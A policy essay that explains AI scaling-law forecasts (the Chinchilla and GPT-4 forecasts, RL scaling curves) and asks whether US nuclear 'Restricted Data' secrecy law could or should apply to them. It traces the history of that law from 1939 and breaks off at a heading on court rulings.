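# Should forecasts of how to build stronger AI models be controlled information?

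## What a scaling forecast says and how it is made

A scaling forecast predicts how well an AI model will perform from its size and the amount of compute and data used to train it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have had formulas for such predictions since at least 2020. They train a series of small models, fit a formula to the results, and extend it to a model that may cost thousands of times as much. Before spending most of the money, they can use the forecast to choose the model's size and the amount of training text, and to estimate how well the trained model will predict text.

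Whether the law should restrict these forecasts is a newer question. United States law treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, whoever creates it, under a category called Restricted Data. A similar rule for AI would be justified only if a forecast helps a rival build a stronger model, its holders can keep it secret, and secrecy is worth the loss to outside oversight and science. Whether these conditions hold depends on what the forecast contains, and people use the word for things as different as a guess about the year 2030 and a set of fitted constants.

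### Tokens, parameters, compute and loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It calculates these probabilities using internal numbers called parameters, and a large model has many billions of them. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which uses a very large body of text.

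Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure of success with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithm of that probability is 1.39 if the model gave the word one chance in four, and 0.69 if it gave one chance in two. The pretraining loss, which developers also report as log-perplexity, is the average of this value over every token of a test text, and lower is better. A loss of 2 means that the model gave the right tokens a geometric average probability of about 13.5 per cent.

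Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training uses. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to six. Training a model with 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of text therefore takes about 5 × 10^23 operations.

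### The formula of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls as a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always changes the output by the same proportion. A formula fitted to such a trend is called a scaling law. The paper recommended training very large models on a relatively modest amount of data and stopping well before the loss levelled off. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

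Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and arrived at a different law:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Many words could follow "I really like", for example. The middle term is the loss added because the model has only N parameters, and it would remain even if the model were perfectly trained. The last term is the loss added because the model trains on only D tokens, for a limited number of steps. Doubling the parameters cuts the middle term by about 21 per cent, and doubling the tokens cuts the last term by about 18 per cent.

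The formula shows what was wrong with Gopher. The table compares Gopher with Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law, and with a hypothetical model that has the same ratio of text to parameters as Gopher but is scaled up until its predicted loss equals Chinchilla's.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla | Enlarged Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion | 571 billion |
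| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | 612 billion |
| Size penalty | 0.052 | 0.083 | 0.041 |
| Data penalty | 0.251 | 0.163 | 0.206 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Compute (operations) | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^24 |

Almost all of Gopher's shortfall comes from the data penalty. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss a little, but its additional data lowers it much more, so it achieves a lower loss than Gopher with similar compute. The enlarged Gopher reaches the same loss only with about 3.6 times Chinchilla's compute. Increasing Gopher's size alone could never have matched Chinchilla, because with 300 billion tokens the formula gives a loss of 1.941 even for an infinitely large model, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.937.

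The 0.06 reduction in loss raises the average probability for the right token only from about 13.6 to 14.4 per cent, but it removes nearly a fifth of the loss above the 1.69 floor. Hoffmann and colleagues also measured better performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0 per cent.

The factor of 3.6 is calculated from the formula, so any errors in the formula carry over to it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) makes a broader comparison by taking the best loss attainable under the 2020 law and estimating the compute needed to match it under the 2022 law. Switching to the 2022 law was equivalent to having 1.75 times the compute for models on the scale of GPT-2 and 4 times for models on the scale of Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. These estimates are of the same order of magnitude as 3.6. Treating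 a scaling law as a secret is initially appealing because knowing the better law was as useful as having roughly two to four times the hardware.

Developers can get most of that gain, though, from a short rule of thumb that they can follow without knowing the constants. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule as about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 and Gopher had between one and two. The survey adds that the rule is right only for a developer who wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A developer who expects millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it is cheaper to run.

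The 2020 law was wrong partly because of how Kaplan and colleagues measured losses. Developers lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model, on a schedule over the course of a training run. Kaplan and colleagues used one fixed schedule and read off losses partway through. Those losses were higher than a run planned for the shorter length would have achieved, which helped tilt the fit towards bigger models. A developer who followed the law could therefore waste money, even though it was smooth and covered many orders of magnitude.

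The 2022 constants are also open to revision. They describe one family of models, one way of splitting text into tokens and one mixture of data, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, called the original fit into question. The proportions have held up better than the constants on other data. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on web text and on computer code, they again found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate.

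### From small runs to a large one

One of the three methods in the 2022 paper shows the procedure most plainly. The team fixed nine compute budgets, the largest of them 3 × 10^21 operations. Within each budget they trained models of many sizes, using more text for the small ones and less for the large ones so that total compute stayed constant. They then plotted final loss against model size. The plot for each budget is U-shaped, because a model that is too small lacks capacity and one that is too large has been trained on too little text. The team fitted a parabola to the points to find the size with the lowest loss. The nine best sizes, plotted against budget on logarithmic axes, lie close to a straight line, and the team extended that line to predict the best size for larger budgets. Their target was Gopher's budget, nearly 200 times the largest of the nine. The three methods gave answers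 between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and the team built a 70-billion-parameter model.

OpenAI went a good deal further with GPT-4, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is still a clear public account of a developer forecasting its own flagship. Its formula needs compute alone:

L = aC^b + c

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss with the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are fitted constants, with b negative so that loss falls as compute grows. OpenAI fitted all three constants to models that used no more than about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without looking at any partial results. It measured loss on its own internal code, which the model had not seen in training. The final loss matched the prediction.

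The engineering made this possible more than the formula did. OpenAI explains that extensive tuning isn't feasible during a run of GPT-4's size, so its engineers built training methods that behave the same way at every scale, and they trained the small models in the fit with the same methodology as the large one. The constants a, b and c therefore depend on the training recipe, meaning the architecture, data mixture, optimiser and settings. A competitor who learned them but trained differently would not have a forecast for its own model.

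In the same report, OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's ability, which is harder. It found that the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, also followed a power law in compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and predicted GPT-4's results from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It registered these predictions before training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group, the published example, was very accurate. Four of the others were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

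OpenAI published the loss curve with compute expressed as a fraction of GPT-4's. The curve showed how accurate the forecast was and that OpenAI had a reliable scaling law, but outsiders could not use the law without knowing how many operations it took to reach a given loss. The report withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and method, citing competition and safety.

A scaling forecast becomes less certain the further it extends beyond its data. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curve in their trend line, so the smallest models and the larger ones pointed to different optimal sizes at high compute. Their methods also disagreed more at larger scales. For a 280-billion-parameter model, one method put the optimal training compute at about 10^25 operations and another at 3.5 × 10^25. This uncertainty is greater for forecasters who have data only from small runs.

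### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers now train models with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. Much of the recent improvement in mathematics, programming and acting as an agent comes from this stage, but for years nobody had a scaling law for RL comparable to those for pretraining.

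Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, supplied one after experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of processor time on graphics chips (GPU-hours). They measured the share of held-out mathematics problems that the model solves. A share cannot go above 1, so they fitted an S-shaped curve in place of a power law. With the symbols slightly simplified:

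R = S + (A − S) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, and S is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, extended it to 100,000, and let the run continue. The later results followed the curve closely.

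The ceiling depended on the recipe. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61, a gain well above the error of about 0.02, judging by three repeats of the team's final recipe. Some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones. A developer with this sort of law can compare recipes on short runs and drop those with a low predicted ceiling, which is arguably more useful than knowing the final score in advance.

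Still, these forecasts extrapolate much less far than those for pretraining. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with one ten-thousandth of the compute. Khatri and colleagues predicted the second half of a run from its first half, with the model and the training problems held fixed. They left a law that also covers model size and pretraining compute to future work. Their held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems. They saw gains carry over to other tests, but did not set out to characterise how.

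Work from October 2026 has made the limits of RL forecasts clearer. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two formulas to RL runs on the open model Qwen3, one with a ceiling and one that rises without limit, then extended the runs to nearly twice the compute. The formulas were often almost indistinguishable over the fitted range, but the one without a ceiling predicted too much beyond it. Mathematics scores followed the forecast, while forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling law exists for arbitrary RL environments because learning in them is non-stationary, meaning that the experience a model learns from changes as the model does, unlike a fixed body of text. RL forecasts currently look usable for a stable training recipe on a familiar kind of problem, if they extend only modestly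 beyond the compute used for the fit.

### Where the forecasts are weak

Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave much about a model's abilities uncertain. Loss is an average over every token in a test text, and most of those tokens have little to do with any ability that a government or a rival cares about. Chinchilla had a lower predicted loss than Gopher and beat it on nearly everything, but it did worse on four of 62 tasks from the BIG-bench benchmark, including logical arguments and mathematical induction.

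Some abilities also appear late in scaling. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that on certain tasks performance begins to improve only when the loss drops below a threshold. Once some models have crossed the threshold, forecasters can use a loss forecast to predict ability and estimate how much compute is needed to reach it. Until then, small models' results don't show where the threshold is, and they can be misleading. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI wrote of such cases that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

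The larger gap is the training that comes after pretraining. In 2023 this training hardly mattered for forecasting capability, since OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after it. It now matters more. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 149 on a composite measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 scores only 137, even though it has a lower loss than o3, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

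Those figures come from Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but says it does not depend on the RL stage. Zvi Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), argues that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from training after pretraining, because its loss barely moved in the almost three years between them. The larger GPT-4.5 was the exception. Someone who obtained OpenAI's pretraining forecasts in 2023 would therefore not have foreseen most of that progress.

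Losses from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company uses its own test text and its own way of splitting text into tokens. Nobody knows the true floor either. The 1.69 in the 2022 formula is an estimate fitted to one body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed loss as a shared measure for the industry. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki conceded four difficulties, including the unknown floor and progress outside pretraining.

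### Five kinds of statement

Talk of "AI forecasts" runs together several kinds of statement that differ a great deal in what they give away.

| Statement | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Public timeline | A date by which someone expects some ability | Usually any formula, and any method |
| Loss trend | A developer's pretraining losses, plotted by date | The compute and the method behind each point |
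| Fitted scaling law | A formula with constants that turns size, data or compute into a loss | Most of what it takes to build a model that obeys it |
| Training recipe | Architecture, data mixture, optimiser and settings | The hardware, the data itself and the trained result |
| Model weights | The learned numbers, ready to run | How the developer arrived at them |

Lorica reports a public timeline from OpenAI's chief scientist, who suggests that a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. Only the fitted scaling law gives a scaling forecast in the strict sense, because a reader can use it to calculate the result of a given compute budget. A loss trend can be extended by eye, but that predicts what one company will have by some date, not what a given amount of compute will achieve.

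The categories in these rows overlap in practice. The ratio of twenty tokens per parameter, for example, is both a finding about a scaling law and part of a training recipe. Khatri and colleagues used their curve to choose their recommended recipe, so they published the two together, along with the code for fitting such curves. A rule that restricted only scaling laws or only recipes would require separating the restricted parts of papers like theirs from the rest.

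### Three test cases

Three cases cover most of the ground on which a control would have to operate.

In the **University case**, an academic trains a few dozen small models, or uses small models whose weights anyone can download, fits a scaling law to them and publishes the formula with its constants. The work uses no company secrets or government money. The largest training run in the fit may be thousands of times smaller than a leading developer's, so extrapolating the law to very large models is uncertain in the way the curve in the 2022 data suggests.

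In the **Laboratory case**, a company has an unpublished scaling law fitted to its own largest training runs, using the actual compute figures. A few staff know the constants and use them to decide what to train next and how much hardware to buy. OpenAI was in this position in 2023, except that it released a chart with a rescaled compute axis. The company's law is more accurate than the academic's where accuracy matters most, and it is tied to a training recipe that is also unpublished.

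In the **Loss-trend case**, a company publishes the pretraining loss of its successive models by date, but not the compute used to train them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes how Pachocki did this for OpenAI in November 2026, with 13 models measured on one fixed set of held-out code. Outsiders can see whether progress is speeding up, but not how much of it came from more hardware and how much from better methods. Raschka praised the release but asked for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would have brought it much closer to the Laboratory case.

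## Restricted Data: nuclear information that is secret from its creation

If the University, Laboratory and Loss-trend cases concerned nuclear weapons, American law could forbid publication in all of them, and it would bind academics as well as government scientists. Congress wrote that rule in 1946. In 1939, physicists had tried to keep nuclear results secret by agreement among themselves.

### Physicists censor themselves, 1939–1940

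Late in 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split the uranium nucleus, a reaction called fission. If each fission released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei, and the chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and was then in New York, wanted to keep Germany from learning how many neutrons fission released. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the campaign for secrecy from letters and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had already answered "Nuts!" to the idea of halting publication when Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French research, on 2 February 1939. Szilard told him that American physicists might soon propose a halt.

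The French heard nothing more for weeks, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard's group had found the same thing independently. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. On 31 March Szilard's circle cabled Paris with a full plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing. Manuscripts would circulate privately among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite doubting it would work.

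Joliot-Curie refused. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history of the American bomb project, Smyth attributed this to one American letter already sent to the *Physical Review*. Weart found other reasons too. The French team believed in open science and doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact promoted by two little-known refugees. They needed credit for discoveries to raise money for work on nuclear power, and they expected copies of papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Within weeks physicists had written to two German ministries and the British government about uranium, and both countries began official research.

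One refusal ended the scheme, because the other laboratories would have given up credit without keeping the secret. American physicists succeeded a year later, when France was falling and the government had told them to arrange any censorship themselves. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of scientists. The committee let harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones to a short list of researchers, promising to publish them eventually under their original dates. It missed an important letter in the *Physical Review* of 15 June on the first step towards making plutonium, whose authors had not seen the connection with fission. Within a few weeks, Breit's committee controlled American publication on fission without legal authority.

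Breit could do this by writing to a handful of editors. AI researchers can post papers online without an editor's approval, so a similar committee would need every author to agree.

### The unpublished graphite measurement

In the best-known success of this voluntary secrecy, Fermi withheld a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite, a form of carbon, could serve. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the result back when George Pegram, who administered the Columbia group, made the same request. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen obtained a much higher figure in Germany. The Germans turned to heavy water, a rare form of water of which they never had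 enough. Weart thought publishing Fermi's value might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, suggests it might have changed the German programme significantly.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this account. Physicists measure absorption in millibarns, a unit of area for how large a target each nucleus presents to a neutron. Bothe and Jensen measured 9.2 millibarns for the best graphite that Siemens could supply in quantity. They then burned a sample, subtracted the absorption of its ash, and arrived at 7.5 for pure carbon. A German colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work if absorption exceeded 7.8. When Park and colleagues simulated the experiment with modern data, they obtained 7.7 for the Siemens graphite and 3.15 for pure carbon.

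The measurement of the graphite was therefore about a fifth too high, and the estimate for carbon was more than twice the true value. The graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, and much of the boron had escaped as vapour when the sample burned. Fermi ran into the same puzzle in the same month. His value of 3.0 for carbon was almost exactly right, but this was largely luck. A repeat of the measurement in 1942 gave 4.9.

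By February 1942 the German Army knew that Bothe's sample had contained some boron, but it still rejected graphite because it considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. Imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, had stopped in January 1940, and German steelmakers were short of coke of every kind. The turning point in the United States was the discovery of an unusually pure coke from one Pennsylvania oil company, followed by an offer of the highest wartime priority for 250 tons of graphite.

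Park and colleagues make a strong case that Germany could not have built a graphite reactor in 1942, but they are less conclusive about 1940. A published value of 3.0 would have contradicted Bothe's 7.5 and given German physicists a reason to look for cleaner carbon a year or more sooner, though they would still have had to obtain it. A rival who learns a scaling law but lacks the hardware to train a large model is in much the same position.

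### From the Smyth Report to the Act of 1946

The government published Smyth's history in August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project for the Army, had approved rules for what it could contain. Smyth could include facts that competent scientists already knew or could deduce, or that a small group could discover in a college laboratory within about a year. The public learned how the project was organised and how the bomb worked in principle, but the Army withheld the technical specifications. Under the same rules, the formula in the University case would be public from the start. The company's law in the Laboratory case would probably stay secret, since no college can repeat the training runs behind it.

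Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of a peacetime law, introduced in December 1945, would have kept this kind of distinction. Basic scientific information, including "all results capable of accomplishment", would have been free. The new Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, could have restricted only the techniques for achieving those results. Applied to AI, McMahon's distinction would free the loss trend, which is purely a result, and restrict the training recipe, which is a technique. A fitted scaling law is harder to place because it describes results, but a developer can also use it to decide what size of model to train.

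Over almost four months of hearings, McMahon's committee found that it could not draw the line. News of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada was also pushing it towards secrecy, and its members doubted that the Espionage Act would protect technical information. In April 1946 the committee dropped the distinction and created a new category, Restricted Data. The House Government Operations Committee traced this history in a 1980 report, which includes a study by Richard Hewlett, the chief historian of the Department of Energy. The definition of Restricted Data began with "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" and also covered the production of fissionable material, such as enriched uranium and plutonium, and its use to generate power. The definition excluded only what the Commission decided it could publish without harming national security.

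In its Senate report on the bill, the committee described nuclear secrets as largely secrets of nature, which other countries could and would discover, and warned that the protection "grows weaker day by day".

Any information within the Act's definition of Restricted Data was secret from the moment someone wrote it down or thought of it, even if nobody had stamped a document. Officials later described such information as "born classified". Quist points out that under the Act officials cannot make information Restricted Data and can only release it. In 1946 this changed little, because nearly everything known about the bomb was already inside a secret government project, but it left the Commission with hundreds of thousands of wartime documents to review. The Commission did not release most research in the physical and biological sciences until August 1948. Even then it kept the fission process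 and every element above atomic number 90 secret, which effectively ruled out open work on uranium, plutonium or reactors.

### What the present law covers

Congress replaced the Act in 1954, mainly because companies wanted to build nuclear power stations. The definition changed little. It now covers all data "concerning" three activities:

1. designing, making or using atomic weapons
2. producing "special nuclear material", the new name for fissionable material
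3. generating energy from that material

The broadest word in the definition of Restricted Data is "concerning". A measurement of how a metal behaves under pressure can concern weapon design even if the person who made it was studying something else.

The Commission could now declassify data if publishing it posed no "undue risk", an easier test to meet than the 1946 Act's requirement that publication do no harm. The Commission's powers over this information eventually passed to the Department of Energy. Data can also leave the category without becoming public. The Departments of Energy and Defense can jointly move information about the military use of weapons into a class called Formerly Restricted Data, which military staff can see with their ordinary clearances. Information about foreign nuclear programmes can move into the ordinary classification system, and the current U.S. Code also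 sets conditions for moving it back.

The government has long held that the Act binds everyone. In 1964 the Commission's staff wrote that the definition of Restricted Data covers information from anyone, including people who had never worked on a government nuclear project. The Act allows people to have ideas about a bomb but forbids them to pass those ideas to anyone without authority to receive them. Quist notes that inventors could even be barred from possessing their own work.

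Under section 224 of the 1954 Act, a person who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign country can go to prison for life. Someone who only has reason to believe the data will have such an effect faces up to ten years. Section 227 sets a fine, without prison, for present and former officials, contractors and licence holders who knowingly disclose the data to an unauthorised person. Section 232 lets the Attorney General ask a court to forbid a disclosure before it happens, as the government did against *The Progressive* magazine in 1979.

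It is doubtful whether Congress meant all this to apply to private work. In 1947 the Attorney General thought it probably had, but suggested adding the words "whatever the source of origin" to remove the doubt. Congress never added them. In 1965 Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, went through the Act section by section and concluded that it gave the Commission no clear power over private data. He argued that Congress would surely have mentioned such a drastic step, and that the criminal sections seemed aimed at treason and conspiracy. The Commission's own lawyer conceded that the argument had "substantial merit" but replied that the Congress of 1946 had been preoccupied with protecting the secret of the bomb.

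### Could the government classify a scaling forecast today?

Officials classify most American secrets under an executive order, a directive from the President to the agencies, rather than under the Atomic Energy Act. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, an authorised official must decide that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. The information must belong to the government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control. The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

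The academic's formula in the University case and the company's in the Laboratory case are both private work, so neither meets the ownership condition. An official who thought either formula dangerous could ask its owner to keep it secret, but could not classify it. Neither formula is Restricted Data unless the model it describes was built for something like bomb design.

If a developer fits a scaling law under a defence contract, however, the work is done for the government, and officials can classify it provided the other conditions are met. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can also order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) names the Act as the only other law by which the government asserts national-security control over private information. The Act might cover a new training method if someone tried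 to patent it, but it would not cover a formula that an academic published without applying for a patent.

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on AI and security relies on voluntary cooperation. It asks developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). It also directs agencies to set up a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI systems and deciding which count as "covered frontier models", The American Bazaar reported. Agencies that run such tests own the results. They could classify a scaling law they fitted to those results, but a law the developer fitted to its own runs would remain private.

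### Centrifuges, lasers and privately made secrets

For its first fourteen years, the nuclear rule hardly affected private knowledge. The Commission gave companies secret reactor data only under contracts or permits that also covered whatever the companies discovered. In 1960, several American firms proposed to develop the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the uranium needed for bombs from ordinary uranium. Centrifuge plants could be small and easy to hide, but much of the recent progress had come from private companies in Western Europe. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, records that the German and Dutch programmes were unclassified at the time.

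The technology was also easier to master than officials wanted. The Commission paid Union Carbide to find out what a centrifuge programme would require. The National Security Archive cites an account in which a team of no more than 15 people had a working group of centrifuges within 15 months.

In 1961 the Commission issued a rule that subjected private centrifuge firms to its security terms even if they had never asked for secret data. Its staff then spent five years drafting a fuller regulation for what they called Private Restricted Data. Critics said the broad definitions were too vague to support criminal penalties, but whenever the lawyers made them more precise, staff complained that they would leave some secrets uncovered. The New York City Bar Association called the wording of the definition "fragile support" for such a limit on private rights and thought the proposal unconstitutional.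 After another revision in January 1969, the commissioners sent the legal questions out for further study and never issued the regulation.

Even without the regulation, the Commission got most of what it wanted by asking. Quist reports that in the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked four companies with access permits to give up their private centrifuge research, and they complied. When KMS Industries, a Michigan firm, began working on laser fusion, which might help in designing hydrogen bombs, the Commission went back to negotiating contracts that involved no money. These contracts gave it a legal hold over the research without testing the Act in court.

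The clearest use of the doctrine on private work came in June 2001, when the Secretary of Energy declared parts of SILEX, a process for enriching uranium with lasers, Restricted Data. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had developed the process, and USEC, an American enrichment company, had acquired it. The Secretary acted under a 1998 regulation that allows only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to make such a decision about private information, in writing and with a public notice. The owners did not object. Their plans depended on government approval anyway, because the United States and Australia had signed an agreement the year before so that the technology could enter the American market.

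SILEX is not the only case of its kind, though people often describe it that way. Secrecy News withdrew that claim after the head of the Energy Department's classification office and a former head recalled others, including the KMS work and another laser enrichment method. The examples are still few, and in most of them the owner was a company that wanted something from the government. An academic who forecasts AI performance from a fitted curve is not seeking a permit, and an AI company can train and sell models without access to secret government data.

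### Four conditions behind the nuclear rule

Restricted Data covered a narrow subject, defined by three activities that few people outside the government worked on. Even so, Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told Congress in the 1950s that nobody outside the declassification office knew for certain what was secret. Scaling laws would be harder to separate from ordinary research, because machine-learning researchers routinely fit curves to training results. The academic in the University case uses the same method as someone improving a translation program. A rule for the Laboratory case could be fairly precise, because it would cover a few constants and compute figures that a small staff knows. The figures in the Loss-trend case are also easy to identify, but OpenAI has already published its own.

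Scarce materials prevented much of the spread of nuclear weapons that people credit secrecy with preventing. A country that understood how the bomb worked still needed enriched uranium or plutonium. The House committee's report observes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 in effect treated nuclear know-how as public and aimed to control the materials. Advanced AI chips are a partial equivalent. They limit who can act on a forecast for a very large model, because knowing the loss trend doesn't reduce the number of chips a rival needs. In the Laboratory case, secrecy would therefore matter mainly against the few rivals that already have the hardware. Chips do little to limit who can produce a forecast, because the academic needs only small models.

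The government had also produced most of the knowledge. In 1946 it already held the documents and employed the scientists or had them under contract, so the law preserved an existing secret. As soon as companies began to produce nuclear knowledge, the Commission's lawyers ran into difficulty. In all three AI cases, the knowledge originates in the private sector. Google DeepMind published the constants of its 2022 scaling law, and a government that wanted to control scaling laws would first have to decide what to do about everything already published.

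Atomic energy had almost no civil uses in 1946, and Congress loosened the rules within eight years, once companies saw a market for reactors. A scaling law, by contrast, has commercial uses from the start. Even in the University case, it helps small developers avoid wasting money. A secret loss trend could not serve as the shared industry measure that OpenAI wants.

The Laboratory case is closest to the nuclear precedent, though it meets only part of it, and the University case is furthest away. Yet the best argument for a born-secret rule applies mainly to the academic. Quist explains that a new discovery might matter so much that the country needs control over it at once, before any official has reviewed it. The government has time to act when a company already guards its scaling law for commercial reasons, but an academic may post a formula the day it is finished. A rule that depended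 on an official decision would come too late to prevent that disclosure. A born-secret rule would apply in time, but it would have to cover researchers who have no idea that they have found anything important.

### An AI version of the definition

Replacing the nuclear terms in the 1954 definition with AI terms gives something like this:

> "Restricted AI Data" means all data concerning (1) the design, training or use of frontier AI models; (2) the production of model weights; or (3) the use of compute to produce AI capability, except data that the Secretary has declassified.

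Each clause covers far more than scaling forecasts. A hospital's notes on how well a chatbot reads scans would count as data concerning the use of a frontier model. The third clause would cover any textbook's explanation of compute and the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. All of this would be secret until released by the Secretary, who would begin with a much larger backlog than in 1947, most of it already on the internet. The criminal provisions would also suit AI poorly. Few people in 1954 could publish something that gave a foreign country a nuclear advantage, but almost any paper that makes training cheaper gives some advantage to a developer abroad, and its author has reason to believe that it will.

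A more careful drafter might use a compute threshold and restrict only unpublished scaling laws fitted to training runs of more than 10^26 operations. That would leave out the hospital, the textbook and the academic, but also forecasts like OpenAI's for GPT-4, which are fitted to runs much smaller than the one they predict. With the same ten-thousandfold gap, a developer could forecast a 10^26 run from runs of 10^22 operations or less. One chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 7,000 hours to perform 10^22 operations, and eight would take about five weeks.

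The drafter could close this gap by restricting any new formula that predicts the loss or ability of a model above the threshold, regardless of which training runs were used to fit it. But anyone can put 10^26 into a formula fitted to small models, and the academic would have made a restricted forecast even if the prediction was poor.

| Information | Nuclear wording adapted to AI | Threshold on the runs used for the fit | Threshold on the model predicted |
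|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on using a frontier chatbot | Covered | Free | Free |
| Twenty tokens per parameter | Covered until declassified | Free | Free |
| New law fitted to small academic models (University case) | Covered | Free | Covered |
| Company's forecast of a 10^26 run from runs of 10^22 | Covered | Free | Covered |
| Company's law fitted to runs above 10^26 (Laboratory case) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
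| Losses by date, without compute (Loss-trend case) | Covered | Free | Free |

The threshold on the fitted runs is the only version that separates the Laboratory case from the University case, and it does so by missing forecasts that a company can make with little compute. The company already has a commercial reason to keep the forecasts it does catch secret. The law would add criminal penalties for staff who leak the constants, and it would bar the company from publishing them or showing them to an outside evaluator who has no clearance.

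## What courts have said about forbidding publication

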